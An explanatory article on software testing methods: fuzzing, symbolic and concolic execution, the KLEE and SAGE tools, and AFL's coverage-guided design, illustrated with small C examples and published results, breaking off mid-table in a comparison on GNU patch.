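# Fuzzing, symbolic execution and hybrid fuzzers, and what their record suggests for testing AI systems

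## Two ways to generate inputs that break a program

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Symbolic execution runs the program on unknowns instead of specific values to work out which conditions an input must meet to follow a given path through the code. A constraint solver then finds an input that meets those conditions. Both methods can produce a concrete input that makes the program fail.

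Symbolic execution is the older method. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) dates it to the mid-1970s. The word "fuzz" was first used in 1990 as the name of a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs, according to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018). Fuzzing is now used mainly in security. According to *Fuzzing* (Godefroid, 2020), Windows alone supports over 360 file formats, and most of the code that reads such files is large, old and written in C or C++. In these languages a program can write past the end of a block of memory (a buffer overflow), and an attacker who can trigger such a write with a malformed image or document may be able to take control of the program.

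Because machine time and engineers' time are both limited, people using these tools have always had to decide when to run more trials and when to reason more about each one. Testers of AI systems face the same choice between sampling a model's behaviour on a great many inputs and analysing the model to construct a few damaging ones.

### One program, two methods

The C function below receives a single 32-bit number, `x`, from outside.

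```c
 1  int check(unsigned int x) {
 2      char buf[8];
 3      int n = 0;
 4      if (x > 0) {
 5          n = 1;
 6          if (x == 0xdeadbeef)
 7              buf[8] = 1;
 8      }
 9      return n;
10  }
```

The test on line 4 is loose, since every value except zero passes it. Line 6 is a hard branch, meaning a condition that very few inputs satisfy: of the 2^32 possible values of `x` (about 4.3 billion), only 3,735,928,559, or 0xdeadbeef in hexadecimal, gets through. Line 7 then writes to the ninth byte of an eight-byte array. (An optimizing compiler might delete this useless write; assume that it translates the function as it stands.)

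To fuzz the function, a tester first writes a harness, a small program that feeds bytes from the fuzzer to `check`. The simplest fuzzer fills the four bytes of `x` at random. Its first run will almost certainly pass line 4. Each run has a 1 in 2^32 chance of passing line 6, so at 1,000 runs a second the average wait is just under 50 days. A hundred machines would cut this to about half a day. If the program compared a 64-bit number instead, one machine would need about 585 million years on average.

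Most fuzzers start from seeds, which are usually valid inputs such as real image files, and mutate them. Godefroid's sample fuzzer changes at most about one byte in a thousand, because the program would immediately reject a more heavily damaged input. A seed can also get the fuzzer past a hard branch if it already contains the required value, as a real image file contains the marker that identifies its format. If the branch requires 0xdeadbeef and no seed contains it, mutation does little better than guessing.

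Symbolic execution treats the same function quite differently. The engine replaces `x` with a symbol, α, and maintains a path constraint: the formula that an input must satisfy to follow the current path. At line 4 both outcomes are possible, so the engine splits the execution in two, one branch with the constraint α = 0 and the other with α > 0. At line 6 the second branch splits again:

- α > 0 and α ≠ 0xdeadbeef, which skips the faulty write;
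- α > 0 and α = 0xdeadbeef, which reaches it.

The engine passes the last formula to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula over integers, bit strings and similar types, or reports that none exist. A single query returns 3,735,928,559. Such queries are usually quick. Godefroid reports that in a sample of 130 million constraints from tests of 300 Windows applications, the solver handled about 99% in a second or less.

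The solver can also show that a path cannot lead to a failure. The MIT lecture notes *Bugs and Symbolic Execution* work through a program that reads `x` and `y`, copies `y` into `x` if `x` is larger, adds one to `x` if `x` is now smaller, and fails if the two sum to 7. Let a and b be the initial values of `x` and `y`. On the path with the copy, both variables equal b, so the failure requires b + b = 7. No integer satisfies this, so the engine drops the path without running it. On the path with only the addition, the failure requires (a + 1) + b = 7 with a < b, and the solver can return a = 0 and b = 6.

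### Concolic execution

Real programs call the operating system, follow pointers and perform arithmetic that solvers handle badly. Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") copes with this by following one real run. If the first input to `check` is 5, the program runs normally while the engine records the branch conditions, α > 0 and α ≠ 0xdeadbeef. The engine keeps the first condition, negates the second, and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies both. Negating the first condition instead gives α = 0. Three runs and two queries thus cover every path through the function. Where the engine cannot express an operation as a formula, it can substitute the value from the real run. Baldoni and colleagues note that the analysis may then miss some executions, and any bugs in them.

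*Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) gives a slightly larger example, a program that compares four input bytes with the letters of "bad!" and aborts if at least three match. The engine starts with the input "good", which matches in no position. It negates the last condition to obtain "goo!", then works backwards through the remaining combinations. The eighth run, on "gad!", triggers the error. The paper puts the chance of a random hit at about 1 in 2^30, but this counts the five failing paths rather than the inputs that follow them. There are 1,021 such inputs, so the chance is about 1 in 4.2 million, and a random fuzzer would take about 70 minutes on average at 1,000 runs a second. Concolic execution still needs far fewer runs on this program, but its advantage is smaller than the published figure implies.

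### Path explosion

The four comparisons in the "bad!" program produce 2^4 = 16 paths, and this growth is the main weakness of symbolic execution. Suppose that `check` also received a string `s` of `n` unsigned bytes and contained this loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (s[i] > 127) count++;
```

Each byte can take either branch independently of the others, so `n` bytes give 2^n paths. Twenty bytes give about a million paths. Thirty-two bytes, a tiny input by the standards of image files, give 4.3 billion, as many as `x` has values. At one second of solving per path, an engine would need 136 years to visit them all. This exponential growth in the number of paths as a program's branches and loops increase is called path explosion.

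The fuzzer doesn't have this problem with the loop. A single random string will almost certainly contain bytes on both sides of 127, so one run will execute every line and both outcomes of the test. That run won't cover every combination of outcomes, but a bug in the loop may not depend on the combination.

Engines can avoid some of the repetition by summarizing a function once and reusing the summary. Christakis and Godefroid (2015), in *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser*, give the example of a program that counts the positive numbers in a list of 100 and fails if there are exactly three. The program has 2^100 paths. A helper function decides whether a number is positive, and its summary has only two cases: it returns 1 if the number is above zero and 0 otherwise. With that summary in the formula, at most four tests cover every branch. However, summaries make the formulas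 longer and harder to solve, and Christakis and Godefroid regard it as an open question when they are worth using.

### Oracles and sanitizers

Neither method can find a bug without an oracle, which is the testers' term for whatever decides that a run has failed. Fuzzers traditionally use crashes as the oracle, since the operating system already reports them. A crash oracle would probably be useless for `check`, because the ninth byte may well be padding or part of another variable. The function would then return normally, and a fuzzer that had finally guessed 0xdeadbeef would discard the input as uninteresting.

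Sanitizers address this problem by having the compiler add checks to a program that turn silent memory errors into visible crashes. The best known, AddressSanitizer, keeps a record of which memory addresses are valid and consults it before each access, so it would stop the program at line 7. It also detects the use of memory that the program has already released. Manès and colleagues give an average slowdown of 73%, while LLVM, the compiler project that distributes the tool, gives a typical factor of two in its *AddressSanitizer* documentation. At a factor of two, the 50-day wait becomes 100 days, which is worthwhile if the fuzzer would otherwise trigger the bug without detecting it.

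To detect other failures, a tester can use a different oracle, such as running two programs that should agree and looking for differences, or writing the requirement into the code as an assertion. The MIT notes suggest an assertion for a bank that no transfer between accounts changes the sum of all balances. Such an oracle requires somebody to know and state the correct behaviour.

### Black, grey and white boxes

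Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much they observe of each run. A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic, usually by concolic execution. A grey-box fuzzer collects some internal information that takes little computation to gather, most often coverage, which is a record of the parts of the code a run executed. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that produce new coverage for further mutation, and the inputs kept so far form the corpus.

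Coverage helps with the "bad!" program because each correct letter reaches new code, which gives the fuzzer a better starting point for finding the next letter. It doesn't help with line 6 of `check` because the comparison there has only two outcomes, so an input with three of the four bytes right produces the same coverage as an input with none right.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and usage varies. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) uses the same three colours but describes white-box fuzzing as analysis of source code, whereas Godefroid and colleagues' tool works on compiled machine code. The 2026 paper also distinguishes between mutating existing inputs and generating new ones from scratch. Generation matters most for heavily structured inputs. For programs that read JavaScript or C, Godefroid considers hand-written grammars usually more effective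 than random mutation or constraint solving.

### Finding a bug and proving that there is none

With either method, anyone can confirm a failing input by running it again. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. A random fuzzer that runs on `check` for 50 days has a 37% chance of missing the one bad value. That chance falls to about 5% after 150 days but never reaches zero. Trying all 4.3 billion values in order would show whether this function has a bug, but inputs of realistic length have too many possible values to try them all, so ordinary fuzzing can never prove that a program is free of bugs.

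Exhaustive symbolic execution can prove that a program never writes outside an array, provided that the program is small enough. If a programmer corrects line 7 to `buf[7]`, the three path constraints still cover all 4.3 billion possible values of `x`, and the function doesn't write outside the array on any of the three paths.

Visiting every path can still miss bugs. Christakis and Godefroid give a function that has no branches and writes to position `x` of a ten-element array. A run with `x` equal to 1 harmlessly covers its only path. The engine must therefore add the safety requirement, 0 ≤ x < 10, to the path constraint and query the solver for an input that violates the requirement. The solver may return −1 or 10, either of which exposes the bug. If it had shown that no such input existed, that access would have been safe for every input on the path.

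They applied this method to the Windows code that reads animated cursors, which has thousands of lines of C in hundreds of functions and had needed a critical security patch in 2007. After three months of work, they concluded that no input from an attacker could cause a buffer overflow in it. The conclusion depends on several conditions. They placed limits on loops whose length depends on the input, fixed a few overflows they found on the way, left out some parts that were not memory safe by design, and assumed that their own tools were correct. They also disabled the shortcuts that normally keep the number of paths manageable, and checked that the solver never ran out of time. In 2020, Godefroid still listed exhaustive symbolic testing of large applications with reasonable resources as an open problem.

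## KLEE and SAGE: what symbolic execution achieved

Symbolic execution can find bugs in software people use every day, even when it cannot prove a large application safe. Two tools that appeared in 2008 showed this for different kinds of program. KLEE, from Stanford University, tests small programs whose source code is available. SAGE (Scalable, Automated, Guided Execution), from Microsoft, tests large Windows applications in the compiled form that customers receive.

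### How KLEE explores a program

*KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) describes a tool that keeps many unfinished executions of a program in memory at once. Each one, called a state, consists of the contents of the registers and memory, the current position in the program, and the path constraint so far. When a state reaches a branch that could go either way, KLEE copies the state and follows both sides. It executes the part the two paths share only once, whereas a concolic engine would have to run the program again from the start to take the other side of the branch.

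KLEE also treats every dangerous operation as a branch. Before a division, it queries the solver for an input that makes the divisor zero, and before a memory access, it looks for one that puts the address out of bounds. It would therefore report the faulty write in the `check` function above without a sanitizer. Cadar and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a 169-line version of `tr`, a program that replaces characters in text. In two minutes, KLEE generated 37 tests that together cover every executable statement. It also found that the command `tr [ "" ""` makes the program read past the end of a string.

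Path explosion appears in KLEE as a growing number of states. When Cadar and colleagues limited KLEE to one gigabyte of memory, the programs in their main experiment each reached a peak of 51,385 states on average. KLEE can hold this many because copied states share each block of memory until one of them changes it.

KLEE alternates between two rules to choose which state to run next. Random path selection starts at the first fork and picks a side at random at every fork until it reaches a state. Suppose a loop has produced 1,000 states on one side of the first fork and the other side has only one. This rule picks that single state half the time, while a uniform draw would pick it one time in 1,001. The other rule favours states that are close to code no test has executed, or that have recently reached new code. KLEE also limits the length of each turn so a state with slow solver queries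 cannot use up the whole run.

The solver was the main expense. In five-minute runs without the two most important optimizations, it took 92% of the running time. One optimization removes irrelevant conditions from each query. If the path constraint contains i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, and KLEE needs to know whether i can equal 20, it sends only the first two conditions to the solver. The other stores earlier answers and reuses them for related queries:

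- If i < 10 and i = 10 have no common solution, then no longer list that contains both conditions has one either.
- If i = 5 and j = 8 satisfied an earlier query, KLEE tries the same values when further conditions join the list, because checking a candidate is much cheaper than searching for one.

Together, the two optimizations cut the average number of solver queries for the same work from 13,717 to 699, and the running time from 300 seconds to 20.

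### Modelling files and system calls

Most programs also depend on things outside themselves, especially the operating system. If an engine passes a request to open a file to the real system, it observes only one outcome, which depends on what is on that disk. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler wanted KLEE to explore every outcome the program might meet, so they wrote substitutes, called models, for about 40 system calls. The models are some 2,500 lines of ordinary C, which KLEE executes together with the program.

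For example, a program may open a file whose name comes from the command line. If the user has set up one symbolic file, the model splits the execution in two. On one path the file opens and its bytes can have any value, and on the other it fails to open. The models can also make other calls fail, as they would on a full disk, which lets KLEE test error-handling code that developers rarely exercise.

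Somebody has to write such models, and a simple model limits what the engine can explore. KLEE's symbolic file system, for example, has a single directory. In short runs on more than 360 other programs, including networking tools and text editors, the tests did not reach high coverage because the modelling was incomplete. The runs still led to 42 bug reports.

### The Coreutils experiment

For their main experiment, Cadar and colleagues tested KLEE on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic command-line tools, such as `ls` and `sort`, that many Unix systems use. Testing the whole collection prevented them from selecting programs that suited KLEE. Coreutils was also a demanding target because its developers had been adding tests for fifteen years.

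KLEE ran for about an hour on each program. Almost all runs allowed up to three short command-line arguments, plus standard input and one file of eight bytes each. For eight programs with disappointing results, Cadar and colleagues read the manual and allowed more or larger inputs. They then added runs with failing system calls. To measure coverage, they ran the generated tests outside KLEE, on ordinary builds of the programs, and excluded library code. They repeated the comparison on 75 programs from BusyBox, a more compact collection for embedded devices.

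| Coverage | KLEE's tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coreutils, all lines | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| Coreutils, average per program | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| Coreutils, all branches | 76.9% | 56.5% |
| BusyBox, all lines | 90.5% | 44.8% |

On Coreutils, KLEE covered 16.8 percentage points more of the code than the developers' tests. It generated 3,321 tests before the runs with failing calls, which raised line coverage only from 79.9% to 84.5%. The gap was larger on BusyBox partly because many of its programs appear to have had no tests at all. Coverage also doesn't measure how well tests check that the output is correct, which the developers' tests do well. KLEE by itself detects only low-level errors and violated assertions.

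KLEE found ten bugs in Coreutils, most of them memory errors that crash the program. Three had been there since at least 1992. The developers had already fixed one in an unreleased version, and they confirmed and fixed the others within two days.

One of the old bugs was in `pr`, which prepares text for printing. To replace a tab with spaces, `pr` calculates T − (p mod T), where T is the tab width and p the current column, and writes that many characters into a buffer of length T. The result never exceeds T when p is zero or more. But backspaces in the text can make p negative, and in C the remainder is then negative too. With T = 8 and p = −1 the formula gives 9, so `pr` writes one character too many. KLEE found the bug by solving for an input that violated the bounds, so no tester had to think of putting backspaces before a tab.

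Cadar and colleagues also checked 67 Coreutils programs and their BusyBox counterparts against each other by giving each pair the same symbolic input and looking for differences in the output. Among other errors, they found that BusyBox's `comm`, which compares two files, could treat different files as identical.

The KLEE paper compares KLEE with a random test generator run for 65 minutes on each of 15 Coreutils programs. On average, the random tests covered less code than the developers' tests and far less than KLEE's. Running 44% more random tests raised average coverage by only one percentage point and made no difference for 11 of the 15 programs. This is good evidence that purely random testing soon stops reaching new code. It doesn't show how KLEE would compare with a coverage-guided fuzzer, because the random generator did not build on earlier tests.

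The experiment also overstated KLEE's relative speed. For 11 of the 15 programs, KLEE completed paths at most a few times more slowly than the random generator completed tests. But the software that ran the random tests added about 13 milliseconds to each one, while starting a program took only about one millisecond. KLEE avoids this overhead because it explores paths inside its own interpreter. Cadar and colleagues call these speeds very crude estimates, and later measurements found that KLEE's slowdown was much larger.

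How far the result extends depends on program size. More than half of the Coreutils programs have between 3,000 and 4,000 executable lines, including the library code they call. Even in this collection, `sort` needed an edit to shrink a large buffer that caused trouble for the solver. Image decoders and office applications are far larger, and they read files of many kilobytes rather than eight bytes.

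### Generational search in SAGE

SAGE was built for such applications. A single run of one large Office program on a 47-kilobyte file executes about 1.5 billion machine instructions, as Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, reported in 2013. Analysing a run of that length is expensive, so Godefroid and colleagues designed a search that gets as many new inputs as possible from each analysis. They call it generational search:

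1. SAGE runs the program on a seed, usually a valid file, with a checker that turns memory errors into crashes.
2. If nothing fails, SAGE records every instruction of a run on that file. It replays the recording with the bytes of the file as symbols and collects a path constraint, with one condition for each branch that depends on the file.
3. SAGE goes through the conditions one at a time. It keeps those before the current one, negates the current one, drops the rest, and sends the result to the solver. Each solution gives a new file, in which all bytes that the formula doesn't mention keep their old values.
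4. SAGE runs the program on every new file and scores each by the number of basic blocks that no earlier run had executed.
5. The file with the highest score goes back to step 2.

In the "bad!" example, the input "good" fails all four comparisons. Negating each condition gives a first generation of four new inputs from a single analysis: "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Each of them can produce further inputs, but only by changing comparisons that come after the one negated to create it. The input "gaod" can therefore lead to "gadd" and "gao!" but not to "baod", which comes from "bood". This rule prevents SAGE from generating the same path twice.

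A depth-first search negates only the last open condition, so it produces at most one new input per analysis. Godefroid and colleagues compared it with generational search on a media player's file parser, where an analysis took more than 25 minutes on average and a test took seconds. In about ten hours, depth-first search produced 18 tests, reached 244 new blocks and found no crashes. Generational search produced 1,253 tests from six analyses, reached 9,564 new blocks and found 15 crashing files.

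Testing many alternatives at once also made SAGE tolerant of wrong path predictions. SAGE replaced multiplication and several other operations with their values from the recorded run, and did not model pointers that depend on the input. As a result, more than 60% of new inputs in some test runs did not follow the predicted path. In a depth-first search, one such error can make the engine alternate between the same two paths forever. In SAGE, an input that repeats a known path scores zero and goes to the end of the queue.

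The scoring had less effect than the design suggests. Godefroid and colleagues ran ten pairs of searches with and without it, and it clearly increased the number of new blocks in only three pairs. They also found no consistent link between rising coverage and new crashes. They warn that these observations come from only two parsers.

### The cursor bug and the choice of seeds

The best-known bug that SAGE found was in the Windows code for animated cursors, the same code that Christakis and Godefroid later tried to prove memory safe. A cursor file contains a series of labelled records, and the label `anih` marks the header. After an earlier security problem, Microsoft had added a check on the header's length, but it covered only the first `anih` record, so a second header could still corrupt memory. Microsoft had fuzzed this code extensively without finding the bug, because none of its seed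 files contained two headers.

SAGE started from an ordinary cursor file with a single header and had no description of the format. The first run gave 341 conditions. After 7 hours and 36 minutes on one processor core, and 7,706 tests, SAGE produced a file in which the label `LIST` had become a second `anih`, and the program crashed. SAGE had rediscovered a bug that an outside researcher reported in December 2006. The result still shows how a solver can put a label where the seeds lack it, because the program's code contains the comparison with `anih`.

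Good seeds still mattered. For one media format, Godefroid and colleagues started SAGE from five valid files and five files of zeros or random bytes. All five valid files led to crashes. Only one of the others did, and it revealed no bug that the valid files had missed. A valid file takes the program deep into its parsing code, which gives SAGE more conditions to negate. No single valid file led to all 12 distinct crashes, and most of the distinct bugs turned up within a few generations of the seed. Godefroid and colleagues therefore suggested searching a few generations from each of many seeds, rather than searching at length from one.

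### SAGE at Microsoft

Microsoft's Windows and Office divisions already had labs of fuzzing machines, and SAGE gradually took over some of them. By 2013 it was running every day on an average of 200 machines and had used more than 500 machine-years. Bounimova and colleagues report that the path constraint in the Office run mentioned above contained 25,958 conditions. Negating them produced 2,980 solvable formulas, each of which yielded a new test. Analysis and solving together took about an hour, or 1.2 seconds per new test.

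The other 22,978 formulas had no solution. This is typical of long paths, because a condition near the end has to be compatible with all the conditions before it. Bounimova and colleagues responded by limiting the time and the number of conditions for each analysis. SAGE could then analyse more than five times as many files per run, and it generated twelve times as many conditions in total.

Running SAGE took constant engineering work. In one session, 62% of 300 runs had failures in symbolic execution because of a change in the compiler that built the programs under test. After engineers fixed the problem, the share fell to 11%. The team built one service to log every run and another to assign jobs and restart machines. Even so, they spent much of the setup time for a new program finding suitable settings by hand.

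SAGE found roughly one third of all the bugs that file fuzzing revealed during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft typically ran SAGE last, after static analysis (inspecting code without running it) and black-box fuzzing, so Bounimova and colleagues conclude that those methods had missed these bugs. Some of the bugs were security vulnerabilities in code on more than a billion computers, and each patch costs millions of dollars, so the effort was probably easy to justify.

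The figure is strong evidence that SAGE found bugs that simpler methods missed, but weaker evidence that it was the better method overall. Other fuzzers found the remaining two thirds of the file-fuzzing bugs. Bounimova and colleagues did not test how many more bugs those fuzzers would have found with another 500 machine-years, or how SAGE would have done if it had run first. The simpler tools in this comparison were also black-box fuzzers, which do not use coverage. SAGE's own developers reported the figure, and Microsoft did not allow them to publish the absolute number of crashes.

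In a 2012 ACM Queue article, SAGE's developers recommended starting with simple black-box fuzzing for any application that nobody had fuzzed before. Once the easy bugs were gone, they advised moving on to white-box fuzzing or writing a grammar for the input format. Microsoft used both black-box and white-box fuzzing.

### After 2008

KLEE became a foundation for other research tools, and that is still its main use. The project's website lists papers and systems that use or extend it, including a method for game servers to verify the behaviour of players' software. Cloud9 spread KLEE-style symbolic execution over a cluster of machines, and S2E applied similar techniques to device drivers. According to Bounimova and colleagues, as of 2013 none of this work outside Microsoft had reported daily use on a scale comparable to Microsoft's.

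SAGE's results were mostly visible inside Microsoft, and Michał Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, later complained that symbolic execution had left little public trace. People outside Microsoft who wanted such a tool had to build their own. In *SMT Solvers for Software Security* (USENIX WOOT’12) and related blog posts, Heelan (2012) described a prototype inspired by SAGE, written in about 10,000 lines of Python. It took 30 to 40 minutes to analyse one run of an average file parser. Heelan thought this tolerable because its tests reached new code much more often than random ones.

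Heelan considered solvers most useful for bugs in integer arithmetic, because their logic represents machine arithmetic exactly. For harder problems, such as determining whether an attacker could exploit a bug, the formula given to the solver also had to describe how the program arranges its memory, and more computing power could not make up for missing information. He suspected that an auditor working alone would get more use from ordinary fuzzing and a lightweight symbolic tool than from a full white-box fuzzer.

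## AFL: keeping the inputs that do something new

Outside Microsoft, large numbers of bug hunters adopted american fuzzy lop (AFL), a fuzzer with no solver, written by Google security researcher Michał Zalewski. Almost nobody knew of AFL until September 2014, when the first fix for Shellshock, a serious flaw in the Bash command shell, proved incomplete. Within days Zalewski reported two more severe Bash vulnerabilities and said he had found them with AFL (Böck 2015, *Fuzzing with american fuzzy lop*).

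Before AFL, Zalewski had tried a more analytical design in Bunny, a 2007 fuzzer that also tried to work out how individual bits of the input affected the program's internal state. He describes the result in the *Historical Notes* of AFL++, the successor project that now maintains AFL's documentation. The analysis made Bunny complicated and brittle, every other program needed a tweak or two, and the tool did little better than brute force, so he abandoned it. He later reasoned that if an analysis makes each run ten times more likely to find a bug but a hundred times slower, users find a tenth as many bugs in the same time. AFL therefore collects very little information about each run, with almost no slowdown.

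### Recording jumps in a 64-kilobyte map

AFL measures edge coverage, the set of jumps from one basic block (a straight run of instructions) to the next. The tester compiles the program with AFL's own version of the compiler, which inserts a few instructions at every branch point. Zalewski's description survives in AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*. With shorter variable names, the inserted code amounts to three lines of C:

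```c
cur = BLOCK_ID;       // random number, fixed at compile time
map[cur ^ prev]++;
prev = cur >> 1;
```

The array `map` holds 65,536 one-byte counters, which the program shares with the fuzzer. The second line XORs the identifiers of the current and previous blocks, which gives a number with a 1 in every bit position where they differ. It then adds one to the counter at that index, so each edge normally has its own counter.

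The shift in the third line preserves the direction of a jump. Suppose block A has the identifier 12 (binary 1100) and block B has 10 (binary 1010). Without the shift, the jumps A→B and B→A would both increase counter 6, and any block that jumped to itself would increase counter 0. With the shift, A→B increases counter 12, B→A counter 9, A→A counter 10 and B→B counter 15.

Edges give more information than blocks. The runs A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E execute the same five blocks, but the second contains three edges that the first lacks. This matters, according to Zalewski, because security vulnerabilities more often come from steps in an unexpected order than from reaching a new block.

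Because the identifiers are random, two edges sometimes share a counter, and AFL may then overlook one of them. Zalewski puts the share of colliding edges at 0.75% for a program with 1,000 branches, 7% for 10,000 and 30% for 50,000. Most of the programs he intended AFL for have between 2,000 and 10,000 branches. A larger map would have fewer collisions, but this one is small enough to fit in the processor's cache and for AFL to examine in microseconds. For programs without source code, AFL uses an emulator, QEMU, and computes the identifiers from memory addresses.

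### What counts as new

After each run, AFL compares the map with a record of earlier runs. It keeps the input if the run took an edge for the first time, or if the count for a known edge fell into a bucket not yet seen for that edge. The eight buckets are 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A block that runs twice where it used to run once therefore counts as a change, but a loop that goes from 47 rounds to 48 does not.

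Take a program in which block A can continue to B or E, and block C can continue to D or back to A. AFL processes three runs in this order:

| Run | Blocks executed | Edges, with counts | New to AFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→B→C→D→E | AB 1, BC 1, CD 1, DE 1 | all four edges |
| 2 | A→B→C→A→E | AB 1, BC 1, CA 1, AE 1 | CA and AE |
| 3 | A→E | AE 1 | nothing |

AFL keeps the second input because no earlier run had jumped from C to A or from A to E. It discards the third, even though no earlier run had followed exactly that path, because it has already recorded the path's only edge with the same count.

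The whitepaper gives A→B→C→A→B→C→A→B→C→D→E as an example of a run that adds nothing. That is correct if only edges matter, but with the buckets AFL would keep the input, since AB now occurs three times and CA twice. A loop has to run a little longer before extra rounds stop mattering. If AFL has already recorded five rounds of A→B→C, in which AB occurs five times and CA four, a sixth round raises the counts to six and five. Both counts stay in the 4–7 bucket, so AFL discards the input.

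AFL avoids path explosion because it doesn't record whole paths. The loop that counts bytes above 127 has about a million paths for a string of 20 bytes, but AFL observes only how often a run takes each side of the test. Counts from 1 to 20 fall into six buckets, so the two sides can supply at most 12 new observations, and AFL keeps at most 12 such strings. For any program, 65,536 counters with eight buckets each allow 524,288 observations. Each input AFL adds must contribute at least one new observation, so AFL can add at most 524,288 inputs, however many paths the program has. Zalewski reports that in practice the corpus grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs, with only 10 to 30% added for new edges and the rest for changed counts.

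The rule also discards information. If a bug requires an unusual combination of edges AFL has already covered, AFL won't keep inputs that reach only part of the combination, so it can't build on them. It would still detect the crash, since it runs every input before deciding whether to keep it, but it would have to hit the whole combination by luck.

### Choosing which inputs to mutate

AFL adds each input it keeps to a queue without replacing the ones already there. This lets it explore features of a file format that exclude each other, such as two methods of compression. An earlier coverage-driven fuzzer by Jared DeMott tried to find a single input with the greatest possible coverage. Zalewski says that this approach had no substantial advantage over blind fuzzing in his tests, but his published figures don't include it.

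As the queue grows, later inputs often cover everything that their ancestors did. AFL periodically picks out a smaller set of favoured inputs, a step known as culling:

1. For every edge on record, AFL finds the input that covers it with the lowest score, where slow runs and large files raise the score.
2. AFL takes an edge that the favoured set does not cover yet and adds that edge's best input to the set.
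3. It marks every edge which that input covers, and repeats step 2 until no edge remains.

The favoured set is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue. AFL keeps the other inputs but skips them most of the time. While there are favoured inputs it has not yet fuzzed, it skips 99% of the others. When there are none, it skips 95% of the non-favoured inputs it has already fuzzed and 75% of those it has not.

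These percentages came from Zalewski's trial and error, and researchers are still working on how to select inputs. *RandSet* (2026) builds the smaller set partly at random. In ten one-hour trials on each program in the FuzzBench benchmark, a greedy variant chose sets of about the same average size but used significantly fewer different seeds over the whole run.

AFL also tries to shorten each input before mutating it. It removes blocks of data in turn and keeps each removal that leaves the coverage map unchanged. Files typically shrink by 5 to 20%. The program runs faster on small files, and a random change to a small file is more likely to affect data that controls the program's behaviour. By default, AFL also stops any run that takes about five times as long as normal, in the hope of finding a quicker route to the same code.

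### From bit flips to random changes

AFL first makes systematic changes to each input, partly because the crashing files they produce differ very little from harmless ones. In *Binary fuzzing strategies* (2014), Zalewski reported the yield of each kind of change on formats such as JPEG, PNG and gzip. Each yield counts only inputs that earlier stages could not have found.

| Stage | Change | Runs per byte of input | New paths per million runs |
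|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | one, two, then four bits in a row | 8 in each of three passes | 70, 20 and 10 |
| Byte flips | 8, 16, then 32 bits | 1 in each of three passes | about 30 |
| Arithmetic | add or subtract up to 35 | about 20 | 2 to 8 |
| Known integers | write values such as −1, 256 or 1,024 | about 30 | 2 to 5 |

For a 1,000-byte file, the bit flips take 24,000 runs and give 0.8 new paths on average. The other three stages take about 53,000 runs and give between 0.2 and 0.4. The number of runs grows in proportion to file size, so the systematic stages can take a long time. AFL lets users switch them off, and *DARWIN* (2022), a study of mutation strategies, notes that this helps most in short sessions.

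AFL avoids some of this work by observing how its changes affect the program's execution path. If changes to part of a file leave the path unchanged, AFL can skip that part in the remaining systematic stages, which cuts the number of runs by 10 to 40% for many verbose text formats. If flipping any of several neighbouring bytes alters the path in the same way, the program is probably comparing those bytes with a fixed value. AFL then adds them to a dictionary of tokens that it can insert elsewhere. Users can also supply dictionaries, such as a list of SQL keywords.

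After the systematic stages, AFL applies between 1 and 64 random changes at once, such as flipping bits, adding small numbers, overwriting bytes, and deleting or duplicating blocks. This stage usually finds at least as many new paths as all the systematic stages together. As a last resort, AFL joins the beginning of one queued file to the end of another and makes random changes to the result, which typically adds about 20% more paths.

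None of these changes depends on an understanding of the format. Nearly all the direction comes from which inputs survive.

### The fork server

The operating system has to load a program, connect it to its libraries and initialize them before the program can read any input. For a small parser, this can take longer than the test itself, so AFL does it only once. The inserted code stops the program at the first instrumented function. For each test, the stopped process uses the `fork` system call to make a copy of itself, which handles the input. The original and the copy share memory until one of them changes it, much as KLEE's states do.

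Zalewski gives a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times for fast programs. With small changes to the source code, a tester can move the stopping point past slow setup code, which makes some programs more than ten times faster. Alternatively, one process can handle many inputs in succession, which can make fast programs at least five times faster.

### A JPEG from the word "hello"

In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (November 2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test `djpeg`, a small program that decodes JPEG images. `djpeg` rejected the file because it did not start with the right byte. AFL tries a set of known integers, including −1, which as a single byte is 0xff, the first byte of every JPEG. When AFL put that byte at the start, `djpeg` still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept it. Random changes to that file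 soon produced the correct second byte, 0xd8.

A fuzzer without feedback would have to get both bytes right in the same run, which has at best a 1 in 65,536 chance. With feedback, it can find them one at a time, each with a 1 in 256 chance. The difference becomes enormous over the dozens of values a complete image requires. After about six hours on eight processor cores and several hundred million runs, AFL produced a valid image, a blank grey one 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. It then used this image as a seed and quickly found more varied ones.

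The method depends on the program checking its input in small steps. In Zalewski's counterexample, the program compares the header with the 14-character string "h4ck3d by p1gZ" in one operation. A file with 13 correct characters takes the same path as one with none, as with 0xdeadbeef in `check`. For this reason, he expected AFL to be much less successful at producing PNG files, and he recommended better seeds. AFL++ has since added an optional mode that logs the values a program compares. In 2014, Zalewski thought that tools that could solve such conditions quickly and reliably in all kinds of large programs were probably still years away.

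### The GNU patch experiment

The JPEG demonstration has no control group. For a comparison, Zalewski tested GNU `patch`, which applies lists of changes (diffs) to text files. He started from a dummy text file and varied the fuzzer's rule for keeping inputs. A long blind session ran roughly as many tests as the guided ones.

| Rule for keeping inputs | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Most advanced file |
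|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting file only) | 156 | 163 | none |
| Blind fuzzing, one round | 182 | 205 | first 2 bytes of an RCS diff |
| Blind fuzzing, long | 228 | 265 | first 4 bytes of a context diff |
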